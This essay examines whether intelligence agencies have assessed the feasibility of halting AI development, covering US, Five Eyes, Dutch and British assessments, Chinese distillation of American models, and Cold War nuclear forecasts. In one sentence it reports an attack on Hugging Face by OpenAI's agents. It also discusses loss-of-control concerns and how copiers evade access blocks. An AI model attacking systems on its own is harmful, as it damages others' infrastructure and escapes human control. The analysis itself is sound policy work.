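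In the assessment's next section, on quantum computing, the analysts do discuss what might hold a technology back. They call the timetable for quantum computers unclear and list several obstacles, such as building larger machines and agreeing on standards. They give no such list for AI, although they say the most advanced work depends on advanced chips.

### How the same analysts judge restraint in weapons

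American analysts don't avoid judging whether rival states will hold back. When they write about weapons, they do it repeatedly.

For instance, ODNI judges that Russia "probably will continue to abide" by the norm against large-scale use of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, unless its war with Ukraine changes significantly. "Probably" means 55–80% on the American scale. ODNI makes this judgement even though it says Russian forces have used chemicals in thousands of attacks in Ukraine. A similar judgement about AI might be that China probably would keep to a limit on large training runs unless it came to believe that the United States was cheating.

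ODNI also reports that during the war Russia suspended the data exchanges required by New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but kept to the treaty's central numerical limits. A state can evidently refuse monitoring and still keep to a treaty's main limits, though its rivals then find it harder to be sure that it is complying.

The analysts have also assessed what might lead China to negotiate. They think Chinese officials probably fear Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, because it could make the United States more willing to use force in a crisis. ODNI thinks this fear is likely pushing China to use international arms control talks, particularly to address the parts of the system in space. Fear of an American lead in AI could conceivably have the same effect, but the analysts don't say whether it would.

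Another difficulty is that private buyers can get around a restriction even when a government tries to enforce it. In October 2025, after President Trump met President Xi in Busan, South Korea, China agreed to stop the flow to North America of chemicals used to make fentanyl. It notified Chinese companies and began requiring export licences, but Mexican traffickers still get supplies by mislabelling shipments and buying unregulated chemicals. Smugglers of AI chips could similarly evade an AI agreement.

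ODNI expects some countries to keep avoiding, abandoning or subverting agreements on weapons of mass destruction, including future ones. It also describes Beijing as deeply suspicious of American intentions and willing to reduce tension when doing so gives China time to strengthen its position. On this account, Beijing might welcome a pause in AI because it could help China catch up, and Washington would distrust it for the same reason. Each side would need good evidence that the other had stopped.

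An analyst could use all this to start estimating whether China would accept and keep a limit on AI. ODNI hasn't published such an estimate, most likely because weapons treaties exist and an AI treaty doesn't, so compliance with an AI treaty isn't yet a practical question. The one-year horizon probably matters too, since few people expected a worldwide halt before March 2027. The National Intelligence Council also offers policymakers more information in a classified setting, and a judgement about AI may exist there.

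### A warning to companies

In June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies issued a joint statement to business leaders. The agencies came from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. One signatory was the cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks.

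In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the agency heads write that frontier models are "anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and will transform both cyber attack and defence. They add, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

"Anticipated" isn't on either the British or the American scale, and the agency heads give no level of confidence. They also don't make clear whether more capable models will appear within months or will already have transformed hacking by then. They wanted company boards to act, so they may have cared more about being memorable than precise.

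They ask companies to repair software flaws faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, replace unsupported equipment, restrict access and rehearse for breaches. They also want defenders to use AI, because attackers already do. They don't mention slowing AI down, which would be strange advice to give these companies. The head of a power company can't halt frontier development, and has to repair the company's software whether or not the United States and China ever sign a treaty.

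The short timescale is another reason not to treat the statement as evidence about a halt. Companies were probably already training the models they would release within months, while governments usually need much longer to negotiate a treaty. An official could expect the next few models on schedule and still think a halt within five years was quite possible.

People who see the same urgency can also draw opposite conclusions about what to do. The agency heads want companies to strengthen their defences because powerful models are coming soon. Amodei expects serious danger on a similar timescale and wants developers to slow down.

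### Copying American models

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused Chinese companies of copying American AI by a method called distillation.

To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions and trains a second model to imitate its answers. If the answers include the first model's written reasoning, the second model can learn to imitate that too. This is usually much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. As Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate, large AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, and Google produces its fast Gemini Flash models this way.

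The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies write that these companies have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies think Moonshot alone distilled 18 American models.

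American companies try to keep such customers out, so the Chinese companies hide who they are. They send requests through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", share pools of premium accounts, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them.

The agencies judge that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop reports that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but doesn't direct it. If so, a promise from the Chinese government wouldn't be enough to end distillation, because it would have to start policing its own companies.

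The agencies' most important claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", and they state it without a probability word. They write that distillation makes development times "significantly shorter", but their summary gives no figure. American companies can see suspicious requests on their own systems, so the evidence that copying takes place is probably good. Outsiders have a much harder time telling how much the copied data contributed to a finished model. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers also publish original research, so copying does not fully explain their progress.

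The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's claim that it trained a model for $5.6 million. They say this figure leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek got by distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). People have often cited the figure to argue that anyone can now build advanced AI cheaply. If the agencies are right, the low price depended partly on somebody else having paid to build a better model first.

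The agencies want to slow China's AI development but take no position on whether the United States should slow its own. They advise American companies to check customers' identities, look for accounts that run day and night, and give suspected copiers less useful answers or quietly switch them to weaker models. This advice would make sense only if the agencies believed that access to American models affects how fast Chinese companies progress and that American companies can restrict that access.

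An American halt would probably also slow Chinese companies that rely on distillation, because they would eventually have no better American model to copy and would have to do more of the expensive original work themselves. Upadhyaya overlooks this possibility in claiming that adversaries "will not slow down."

But they could first use existing American models to close much of the gap. According to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, the agencies say distillation can reduce the compute, electricity and basic research that a developer needs. This would make compute limits less effective. For example, a developer might use distillation to build a highly capable model while staying below the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill.

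American companies could also continue their research but stop selling access to their best models. That would leave copiers with less to work from. It wouldn't slow frontier development in the United States, though, and it would widen the gap in access that worries Fist and Khan.

### The Dutch analysis of 2024

The fullest of the four documents is also the oldest. In December 2024, the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) published *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Amplified threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"), an analysis for a broad audience.

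Their main conclusion is that AI "very likely" amplifies various existing threats to Dutch national security. In the introduction they claim that it will amplify nearly all existing threats, but they call this broader claim only "likely". They are mostly thinking of hackers, spies, terrorists and others who already mean harm and can now work faster and with less skill.

Unlike the American agencies, the Dutch services explain why they expect progress to continue. They attribute the recent acceleration to scientific breakthroughs, greater computing power and the large amounts of data people create online. They write that none of these seems about to stop, so they expect AI systems to become steadily more powerful. They add that developers can use generative AI to build new AI systems, which makes exponential growth possible.

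This is a real argument for continued progress, but it concerns trends that nobody has tried hard to stop. Governments could affect all three by restricting chip sales, changing the law on training data, and moving public money away from some kinds of research, although they would find it hard to prevent scientific breakthroughs altogether.

The services give two examples of governments slowing AI. They write that American export restrictions are holding back Chinese development by making it hard for China to get the advanced chips it needs to train large models. They also write that China's censorship rules have made research harder and led Chinese companies to invest less in generative AI. Investors put $67.2 billion into AI in the United States in 2023, compared with $7.8 billion in China.

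The Chinese government wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its censorship rules slowed down its own companies. It imposed them because it also cared about political control, and it presumably accepted slower AI development as a side effect. This is some evidence that a government with strong incentives to develop AI can give up some speed for something it values more. The evidence is limited, since Chinese companies kept developing AI and have advanced a great deal since 2024.

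The services come closest to judging a halt when they discuss the great powers' motives. They write that technological leadership matters so much that these states will use every opportunity to build up knowledge of AI and to deny it to others. The services make this forecast while warning about company takeovers, espionage, sabotage and theft. Taken literally, it would rule out any agreement to hold back, but they don't consider what the great powers would do if a rival offered to stop, and they give no probability for the forecast.

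They are also pessimistic about international agreements, writing that China and Russia show a structural willingness to break them when this serves their interests better. An AI treaty would therefore last only as long as both countries thought they gained more from keeping it than from breaking it. This is a serious difficulty, but a treaty could still make cheating unattractive, for example because other countries would notice quickly and resume their own work.

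The services had little reason to examine a halt, because they thought the danger was small. They described the chance that AI would take control of people, and so affect national security, as "very small" for the time being. They wrote that no AI system of the time could do this, although they didn't rule it out entirely. In their introduction, they said more categorically that AI would certainly not mean the end of humanity. People could lose control of AI and survive, so the two claims are about different events, but "certainly" is still difficult to justify if a loss of control is possible at all.

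Some of this now looks dated, such as the services' statement that most experts thought it an open question whether AI would ever match the full range of human abilities. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would probably lead the services to look more closely at AI systems acting on their own, though it was far from a takeover.

The Dutch services are also cautious about shaping AI development. They cite the Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government and argues that AI is too broad and varied for officials in one or a few ministries to steer properly. They report that the Netherlands wants technological leadership partly to help influence how AI develops, but they don't assess how much influence a country of its size could have.

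### Canadian material

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service wrote a brief on AI in 2021, but the public saw it only in 2023. If an agency wrote a secret judgement in 2026 about halting AI development and released it two years later, AI might have changed so much by then that the judgement no longer applied.

The 2025 workshop co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office dealt more directly with international cooperation on AI, but it was a policy exercise in which officials and outsiders explored scenarios. In their report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe what governments may need to do, but no agency has endorsed the report.

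| Document | Date | Main judgement | Slowing or halting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIVD, MIVD and NCTV, analysis of AI and national security | December 2024 | AI "very likely" amplifies existing threats | Expects rapid progress to continue; reports that US export limits slow China; no judgement on a halt |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, workshop report (a policy exercise, not an agency's judgement) | Workshop held in 2025 | Avoiding the worst global risks will probably take cooperation among the governments that host the leading companies | Concerned with what governments need to do |
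| ODNI, annual threat assessment | March 2026 | China is the most capable competitor and aims to lead by 2030 (no probability word) | No judgement in the AI section |
| NSA and partners, Five Eyes statement | June 2026 | Frontier AI will transform cyber attack and defence, on a timeline of months ("anticipated") | Silent; takes the arrival of stronger models as given |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, advisory on distillation | September 2026 | Six Chinese companies copy US models on an industrial scale, "likely" with their government's awareness | No position on a halt; assumes that US companies can hinder the copying |

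### Assuming progress and judging that nobody can slow it

All four documents predict or assume that AI will keep improving. The analysts may have studied how an attempt to stop AI would go and concluded that it would fail, or they may assume continued progress because it is the safest thing to plan for.

Planning for progress makes sense even if a halt is fairly likely. Suppose there were a 30% chance that governments would freeze frontier AI next year. A hospital that repaired its software would waste some money if the freeze came, but it could lose its computer systems if it waited for a freeze that never came. The cyber agencies should give the hospital the same advice whether the chance of a freeze is 30% or 3%, so readers can't infer from that advice how likely the agencies think a freeze is.

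The way agencies define a threat has a similar effect. The AIVD, MIVD and NCTV write that AI itself is not a threat to national security, and that the threat comes from particular uses and the intentions of the people behind them. Analysts who start from this definition ask what a hacker or a foreign army could do with better AI, and take the improvement itself for granted.

Some of the agencies' statements are conclusions, not just descriptions of method. The Dutch services give reasons for expecting progress and predict that the great powers will compete hard. ODNI makes a factual claim about China's aims. These conclusions are reasonable, but they describe a world in which nobody has seriously tried to stop AI.

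A simple calculation shows how little such a forecast reveals about whether a halt could work. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the leading governments will seriously try to halt AI in the next few years, and that progress is certain to continue if they don't. Then:

chance that progress continues = 95% + (5% × chance that a serious attempt fails)

With a 5% chance that governments seriously try to halt AI, progress has a 95% chance of continuing if every attempt would succeed and a 100% chance if every attempt would fail. An American analyst could call continued progress "almost certain" in both cases, even though a halt is achievable only in the first. The forecast depends almost wholly on whether governments will try, which is the decision the minister reading it has to make.

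To judge that nobody can slow AI, analysts would have to imagine a particular attempt to slow it and work out how rivals would respond. They would need to specify which countries took part, what each offered and how they checked on one another. ODNI does a small part of this for Russia and weapons of mass destruction by stating the condition under which Russia might change its behaviour. It does nothing comparable in its page on AI, where, despite its own rule about stating assumptions, it doesn't say how the competition with China would change if frontier development slowed.

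The agencies' silence about a halt doesn't mean they privately think one would work. They may think it hopeless, or may not have studied it. Their silence isn't support for shaping AI development either, because a threat assessment that doesn't mention a halt also doesn't compare one with safety tests, export controls or any other policy.

The documents give good evidence for the first premise of Upadhyaya's argument, that strong economic and military incentives drive AI development. The evidence is mixed on her second premise, that no company or government can stop all the others. A worldwide halt looks difficult because Washington and Beijing distrust each other and companies easily evade restrictions, but chip controls have slowed China, and Chinese companies seem to depend partly on American models. The agencies provide almost no evidence on her other two premises, that governments would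 lose influence if a halt failed and that they have the most influence early on.

The four documents come from a small group of allies, all worried about Chinese AI, so they can't represent what intelligence agencies in general think. Germany, Estonia and the Nordic countries also publish threat assessments, which might add more. A Chinese assessment of whether the United States would keep to a halt would be at least as useful, because an agreement would depend just as much on China's view of the United States.

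## What intelligence chiefs say, and how their roles bear on it

The heads of intelligence agencies also discuss AI in speeches and interviews, which probably reach more people than written assessments. Three of them did so between June and October 2026: John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA; Jay Clayton, US director of national intelligence; and Sir Ken McCallum, head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. As far as press reports show, none of them assessed whether governments could halt or slow AI. They did say that rivals are moving fast and that their own countries must keep up. Anyone who thinks AI is unstoppable can easily quote these remarks in support.

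### Why a speech is weaker evidence

A written assessment has to satisfy people who didn't write it, such as the members of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, and is supposed to follow rules on probability and confidence. A chief may show colleagues a draft speech, but they don't have to agree with it, and the chief doesn't have to say how likely or how well supported its claims are.

Besides informing people, chiefs may give speeches to attract recruits, ask for money, prompt companies to protect themselves, or defend the government they serve. In October McCallum set out to rally the British public to help protect national security, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026), Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, praised his focus on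 ordinary people but thought he understated the role of social media algorithms in radicalising the young. Such a speech leaves a lot out, and we can infer little about the agency's views from the omissions.

Ratcliffe's reported remarks on technology theft were harder to check than a later government advisory on the same subject. On 30 June he spoke in Washington at a conference held by Amazon Web Services, which sells computing power to companies and governments. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, he accused America's rivals of trying to steal its technological advances and use them for their own ends. Ten weeks later the NSA, CISA and the FBI made a similar accusation in their advisory on distillation, but they named the companies and described their methods. American AI companies can check much of this against their own records, and the accused companies can dispute it.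 Ratcliffe may have had equally good evidence, but his remarks, as reported, didn't include specific claims that listeners could check.

He also said that the United States must act quickly because its rivals are pushing ahead with AI. The claim about rivals is an intelligence judgement, but the need to act quickly is a policy conclusion. A president could conclude differently and, for example, try to agree on limits with the rivals before they catch up.

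Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that the news agency AFP took the speech as support for the Trump administration's recent firmness over the release of advanced models. Earlier that month, the government had made Anthropic cut off foreign citizens' access to its two strongest models. The speech's warning about rivals therefore helped to justify government control over who could use AI companies' products, though such warnings can also be used to argue for leaving those companies alone.

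### Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump put Clayton in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", Trump wrote in a post quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). The other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

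The task force has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the federal government should play. The report is due about 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. Under its charter, the task force is also to review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents, and to recommend better responses within existing legal authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

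Clayton will also carry out policy. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force will put into practice the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September. Clayton may allow the companies to set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards. He knows this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for American stockbrokers.

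Under these instructions, the task force has little scope to recommend a halt. It has to keep the United States in the lead using powers the government already has, so it can recommend safety tests or better incident reporting. A halt would almost certainly need a new law, and it would conflict with the task force's main purpose. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force is focusing on using current law to get companies to behave responsibly. If its report doesn't recommend a halt, readers can infer almost nothing from that about whether one was achievable.

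Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He may be right about the danger of losing a race, but his remark doesn't address whether the race could be stopped. If the United States and China both stopped at the same level and each could check on the other, neither would have to fear being overtaken by the other. The remark is therefore a strong argument against an American halt that China ignores, but hardly an argument against a joint one. It also omits the risks of being first, such as losing control of a system that nobody has had time to test properly.

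Clayton's two jobs could conflict. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that the director of national intelligence heads the American intelligence agencies and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. Trump said on 29 September that he didn't want to work with President Xi on governing AI. If Clayton's analysts concluded that China would probably accept a joint slowdown with inspections, he would have to give the president unwelcome news as his intelligence adviser, while also presenting evidence against his own mandate as head of the task force.

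Analysts who know what their director is trying to achieve may soften a finding before it reaches him, or avoid investigating the question at all. American law requires the director to appoint someone to protect finished intelligence from political considerations, but this safeguard is weaker when the director has a policy of his own to carry out.

Combining the jobs has some advantages. Officials often make technology policy without reading the relevant intelligence, whereas Clayton can see all of it and act on it. He also has experience regulating companies, and Gold reports that he has received mostly positive reviews in Washington so far. Still, the conflict comes from combining the roles, so even a very capable director would face it.

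### McCallum and the AI Threat Assessment Centre

Britain has divided the work differently. On 13 October McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. It draws on the AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced models; the National Crime Agency; and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The centre's staff will use all kinds of sources to "separate the bluster from the realities", according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026).

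Asked how the centre would work, McCallum said that the government, not the centre, would decide how to respond to the threats. The Egyptian site elbalad.news gives the fuller account of his answer in *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*. He said the centre would study emerging trends and help Britain decide which AI threats matter most. He also wanted to stop departments from causing confusion with conflicting assessments.

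UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK* reports that the AI centre is MI5's third threat assessment centre, after those for terrorism and threats from states. The terrorism centre is an encouraging precedent because it sets Britain's public threat level independently of ministers.

A single agreed assessment is easier for ministers to use, but it can hide disagreements they should know about. The AI Security Institute's engineers might think a dangerous capability is a year away while police officers think criminals are far from using it. An assessment can record such a dispute, as the 2002 American estimate on Iraq's weapons did.

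In the speech, McCallum was fairly careful to separate what MI5 has seen from what it fears. He said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He called AI's potential to help with biological weapons "not yet realised", but gave it more weight than any other misuse. In answer to questions, he said that unsophisticated groups might gain dangerous knowledge if the safeguards in AI models failed, and that AI might also generate new pathogens.

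He then turned to the dangers of AI itself, which he said people in the field call the alignment problem. According to LBC, he said that people have never had to face anything able to out-think them, and that MI5 was among those giving the problem serious attention. A year earlier, he had said that AI systems acting without human control could one day threaten security, but that he wasn't predicting the doom of science-fiction films (Insurance Journal, 2025). He seems to have become more worried since then, although two speeches are weak evidence of a change.

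If history offers no precedent, analysts should have low confidence in any forecast of how governments would behave once they faced such a system. Governments might race harder, or fear might push them into an agreement they would refuse today. McCallum didn't draw this conclusion in his reported remarks, but it is a reason to doubt confident claims that rivals would never stop.

He did express a policy preference, saying that Britain's adversaries want to harness AI, so "we must stay ahead". The new centre's staff work in his agency, so they would have to contradict him to conclude that a joint slowdown would make Britain safer than staying ahead. This is a milder problem than Clayton's, because McCallum doesn't run AI policy and his centre has no mandate to keep Britain in the lead.

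The centre may also be the wrong body to ask about a halt. MI5 knows a great deal about terrorists and foreign agents in Britain, but MI6, which gathers intelligence abroad, and the Joint Intelligence Committee are better placed to judge whether China would keep to a treaty.

### How an agency's work affects its judgement

Even an agency with no policy to defend has reasons to expect the worst of rivals, because its officials have far more to lose from wrongly trusting a rival than from wrongly distrusting one. If the agency assures ministers that a rival will keep an agreement and the rival cheats, everyone can see the mistake. But if ministers refuse to sign because the agency warned of cheating, nobody can show that the rival would have complied.

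Suppose, for illustration, that wrongly reassuring ministers would damage an agency head's reputation nine times as much as wrongly warning them. If the chance that the rival will cheat is *p*, the expected damage is 9 × *p* from reassuring them and 1 − *p* from warning them. Warning is therefore the safer choice for him whenever *p* is above 10%. People who hear him say that the rival will cheat may assume he thinks it more likely than not, when he may only think the chance is above 10%.

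An agency that gave a probability would avoid this misunderstanding. It might be right to warn of even a 10% chance of undetected cheating on an AI treaty, because such cheating could be disastrous. But a 10% chance of cheating doesn't show that an agreement is infeasible.

Agencies also see rivals at their worst. McCallum said that MI5's cases involving hostile states had quadrupled in a decade, and that it now spends more of its resources on them than at any time in the Cold War. Most concern Russia, Iran and China, and they include sabotage, arson and assassination plots. Someone who deals with these cases every day will find it hard to imagine those governments keeping a promise. Yet states keep some agreements with enemies they are attacking in other ways. ODNI's analysts expect Russia to keep respecting the norm against large-scale use of weapons of mass destruction.

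The pace of AI worries McCallum. According to elbalad.news, he said that MI5 has teams who study what Britain's adversaries might do over the next five years, and that AI is shortening their timescales. He sees it as his job to make MI5 change faster than people usually find comfortable. This is reasonable management, but an organisation that has spent a year preparing for rapid progress may start to treat that progress as certain.

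Intelligence agencies also use AI. According to CyberScoop, GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler said her agency had spent months building cyber defences that use AI agents and putting them into its operations. McCallum said in 2025 that AI made the British security services more effective, and Ratcliffe said the CIA was adopting American technology. Agencies might therefore dislike a halt that kept better tools from them.

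I would not put much weight on this motive alone, because a worldwide halt would deny the same tools to hostile agencies, and most proposals would leave existing systems in use. Agencies might gain from a treaty, since governments would need them to watch for cheating.

 

### What secret evidence adds

Defenders of the agencies can reply that the chiefs know things outsiders don't. An agency may have intercepted Chinese officials discussing whether they would accept limits, or found data centres that Beijing hasn't disclosed. If so, it could have better evidence for its pessimism than outsiders have for their optimism. That possibility is a good reason not to dismiss a chief's view just because it suits his employer.

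But secret evidence could point either way. Chinese officials might privately fear losing control of AI more than state newspapers suggest, which would give the agencies grounds for more optimism than the public has. Beijing and Washington may also not have decided yet what they would accept, in which case there is no answer for the agencies to find.

*Spook season with McCallum* (2024), an opinion piece in the left-wing British newspaper Morning Star, argues that people should be "doubly suspicious" of political speeches by unelected officials. It complains that McCallum withheld his evidence that Russia and Iran wanted to cause mayhem in Britain, and that the security services have publicised bogus evidence before. The piece is partisan, and people can't tell a false warning from a true one by suspicion alone. But it does identify a real problem. When a chief says his evidence is too sensitive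 to share, the public can't tell whether it is strong or weak.

Governments could make the difference easier to see without exposing their sources. Analysts who don't answer to the person running AI policy could publish a short judgement on a specific offer. They might write that China would be unlikely to accept a joint limit on large training runs within two years, even if the United States accepted inspections. They could state separately that their confidence was low, and add which assumptions mattered most and whether any agency disagreed. Legislators who are allowed to read secret material, such as those on Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, could then tell the public whether the evidence supported the judgement.

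Agencies could also publish forecasts that outsiders can score, such as the chance that a Chinese company will match the best American model within a year. A good record wouldn't prove the agencies right about a treaty, but it would be a reason to trust them on China's progress.

Until then, a chief's statement deserves more weight when it goes against the interests of his office. If Clayton's task force reported that China would probably agree to a joint slowdown, people should take that very seriously, because his position gives him reasons to say the opposite. If it reports that China will never slow down, they should ask to see the analysts' own judgement and ask whether they wrote it before or after the president chose his policy.

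## How well agencies judged whether earlier technologies could be restrained

It is too early to score what agencies have forecast about AI, but they have a long record on nuclear and biological weapons, part of which governments have declassified or investigated. American analysts followed the spread of nuclear technology well, though they sometimes badly misjudged what countries would do with it. Western agencies took about fifteen years to learn how large the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme was, and in 2002 they were confident that Iraq had weapons it had destroyed in 1991.

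### Which countries would build the bomb

In June 1957 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. That month the American intelligence agencies finished their first National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement, on which countries might get them next. According to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), the analysts thought up to ten more countries could make a few weapons. They were nearly certain that more countries would have nuclear weapons within a decade, and that "effective international control will be increasingly difficult to achieve".

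The agencies were right in 1957 that more countries would build nuclear weapons. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and the historian Avner Cohen found that Israel had a usable weapon by May 1967. But the agencies gave Japan an even chance of building one and thought Sweden likely to, and neither did. They were also too pessimistic about international control. In 1968, governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, under which states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. Nearly every country has since joined.

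*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a survey of six decades of forecasts, found that independent experts were often more pessimistic than the agencies. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation, although Canada already had. That year the National Planning Association, an American research body, ranked countries by their industry and technology and concluded that 12 could produce plutonium weapons within five years. Yusuf thinks forecasters of this period went wrong partly because they looked at technology and neglected intent.

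By 1963 the agencies were treating ability and intent as separate questions. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) listed eight countries that could build the bomb within ten years. It estimated how long each country would need after deciding to build one, and separately assessed whether the country would make that decision.

| Country | Time needed after a decision | Forecast of the decision | What happened |
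|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | Unlikely | Never built one |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Would probably try within several years, unless outsiders deterred it | Usable weapon by 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | Uncertain | Never built one |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | Peaceful work only, for the next few years | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 years | Unlikely under Nehru; probably not because of a Chinese test alone | First test in 1974 |
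| Italy | 5–6 years | Highly unlikely without a radical change in public feeling | Never built one |
| Japan | 5–6 years | Unlikely within ten years | Never built one |
| China | First test possible in early 1964, more likely late 1964 or after | Already under way | First test in October 1964 |

The analysts concluded that nuclear weapons would not spread widely over the following ten years, which was an excellent forecast. They made some technical mistakes, such as expecting China to use plutonium when it used enriched uranium, but they judged most of the decisions correctly.

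Four months earlier, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told President Kennedy that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade. In the June estimate, analysts also named eight countries, though not the same eight, and they expected most of them to hold back. Yusuf's statement that the estimate repeated McNamara's forecast is therefore misleading.

Their later work was less accurate. Days after China's test in October 1964, they estimated a better than even chance that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. India took almost ten years to test a device and many more to turn it into a weapon. In December a CIA paper concluded that Israel had probably decided not to build the bomb, but Israel had one less than three years later. The October estimate was more accurate about other countries. The National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National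 Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* shows that the analysts still thought a Japanese or West German bomb unlikely.

A researcher writing for Good Authority, a political science site, compared how American, British, and East and West German agencies tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. The Americans did best, followed by the British, and Western agencies had a remarkably good record of tracking the spread of nuclear technology. Intentions are harder to track, since a country's own leaders may not know whether they want a bomb or how soon.

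### Kennedy's warning

On 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven by 1975, after India's test. At the start of 2026 there were nine, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026): the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built six weapons and later dismantled them.

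Kennedy attached the condition "unless we are successful" to his numbers, which people often quote as a failed forecast. He was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests and describing what might happen without one. Governments signed a partial test ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed. The low number of nuclear powers may therefore be evidence that the warning worked. It can't show that Kennedy was wrong about what might happen if nobody acted, because governments did act.

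If officials warn that rivals will race to build dangerous AI systems, and governments respond with an agreement, the warning will likewise look exaggerated afterwards.

### Why most countries held back

The Non-Proliferation Treaty isn't the only reason more countries didn't build nuclear weapons. In 1963, five years before the treaty, the CIA's analysts wrote that apart from China and Israel, only time and "self-imposed restraints" kept the candidate countries from acquiring a nuclear capability. These restraints came from opposition at home or abroad, the cost, and the lack of a strong reason to go ahead.

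The analysts also considered what effect a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would have if the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could agree on one. They thought China would almost certainly refuse to sign and that France and Israel probably wouldn't join either. Even so, they expected the treaty to make other countries outside it more hesitant to build the bomb, and to strengthen domestic opponents of the bomb. China and France stayed out until 1992 and Israel has never joined, yet the treaty became the main barrier to further spread.

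They were less successful with the Soviet Union. They believed it wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons but not enough to change its policy, and noted that it would accept an agreement only on "unacceptable terms". One was that West Germany have no part in any joint NATO nuclear force. The United States later dropped its plan for such a force, and the two governments agreed on the treaty. The Soviet objection, which had looked fixed, depended partly on a US decision that American analysts were badly placed to forecast.

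Alliances mattered too. The analysts thought West German interest in a national bomb would rise if Germans began to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* credits three barriers with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons: treaties, American security commitments to allies, and penalties such as sanctions for countries caught trying to build them. Researchers can't easily separate the effects of these barriers. South Korea, for instance, abandoned a secret weapons effort in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, which had leverage because it also protected South Korea.

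These barriers may not last. DW (2026) reports that more governments are again relying on nuclear weapons for their defence, and that nuclear policy in Finland and Sweden has changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Still, the record shows that restraint can hold for sixty years, which is very valuable even if it later fails.

### "No hope" of stopping the spread

A CIA study from December 1975, the year after India's nuclear test, came closer than any of these estimates to what people now say about AI. It said that nuclear materials and technology were already too widely available for regulation to work, and that there was "no hope of preventing nuclear proliferation". It suggested that the United States might still influence the choices of would-be nuclear states, for example by persuading them not to go too far towards usable weapons. Yusuf adds that the most realistic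 policy available was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts".

The study named ten countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Only Pakistan and South Africa developed them, and South Africa later gave them up. North Korea, which wasn't on the list, first tested a bomb in 2006.

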